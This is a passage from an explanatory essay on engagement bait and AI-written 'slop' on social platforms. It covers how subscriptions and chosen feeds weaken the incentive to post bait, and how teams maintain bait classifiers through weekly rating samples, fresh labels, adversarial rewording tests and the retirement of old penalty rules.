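Platforms could also make gaming less worthwhile. A reader who pays for one writer can cancel after a few disappointments, so a trick that gets a single click is worth less to that writer than to someone paid by the view. A subscription company also doesn't earn more from each extra hour of use, as the Netflix engineer argued. But subscriptions don't remove the problem. Substack, where readers subscribe to individual writers, added a tool in July 2026 that estimates how much of a post AI may have written, and writers can switch it off. X's new scheme still pays by the view, though it counts only views by paying subscribers.

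Feeds that users choose weaken the incentive in a different way, since a ranking trick can't reach someone who doesn't use the ranking. In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes reading X entirely through a list of accounts he picked. He moved to lists because the chronological feed now needs an extra click each time, and he built his list with a browser extension. Most people won't go to that trouble, so the default feed matters far more. If 2% of users read through lists, a creator of bait would lose about 2% of the potential audience, which is too little to change what anyone posts.

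Competition between recommenders might change the default. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates a network whose members either cooperate or cheat, and can replace neighbours who cheat them. A recommender suggests the replacements, and engagement is the number of times people switch. Always recommending cheats produces high engagement because people keep switching, but it leaves members badly off. They generally did better when recommenders competed than with an engagement maximiser or no recommendations. This is a toy model, and its members don't write posts to please the recommender, so we can learn little from it about bait.

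### What maintenance involves

A team needs to know how much bait people are seeing now. The simplest way to find out is to draw a random sample of views every week and have raters label the posts. About 4,700 labels are enough to measure a rate of 2% to within 0.4 percentage points, so a rise to 3% would stand out. The team should also rerun the classifier on a fixed set of old posts. If it still does well on the old set but badly on the new sample, the content has changed. If it does badly on both, the software is probably broken.

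Training needs fresh labels too. LinkedIn's editors and content managers mark thousands of posts as generic or original, usually with several reviewers per post, according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*. Reports from its "seems like AI slop" button also help train the classifier. These reports arrive quickly and help engineers spot new kinds of slop, but people also press the button on posts they dislike for other reasons, so the reports can't replace the random sample.

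In adversarial testing, engineers play the creator's part before real creators do:

1. They take a few hundred posts that the classifier catches.
2. They have a language model reword each one to escape detection.
3. They discard rewordings that no longer make people want to comment.
4. Raters label the rest, mixed with honest posts that look similar, and the engineers retrain on both kinds.

This would probably have found "which of these would your dad say?" before any creator thought of it. The honest lookalikes are meant to protect the useful guide. Cheap text generation helps the defenders here as much as the creators. But testers who start from known bait are unlikely to invent a completely new trick.

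Old rules need attention as well, because their mistakes add up. Twenty separate penalties that each hit 0.5% of honest posts, independently, will together hit nearly 10% of them. To find out whether a rule is still needed, engineers can switch it off for a random group of viewers and check whether those viewers see more bait. A small test won't bring back creators who gave up the trick years ago, so the rule may look less useful than it is. It is safer to remove the penalty but leave the classifier running for several months, and to restore the penalty if that kind of post reappears.
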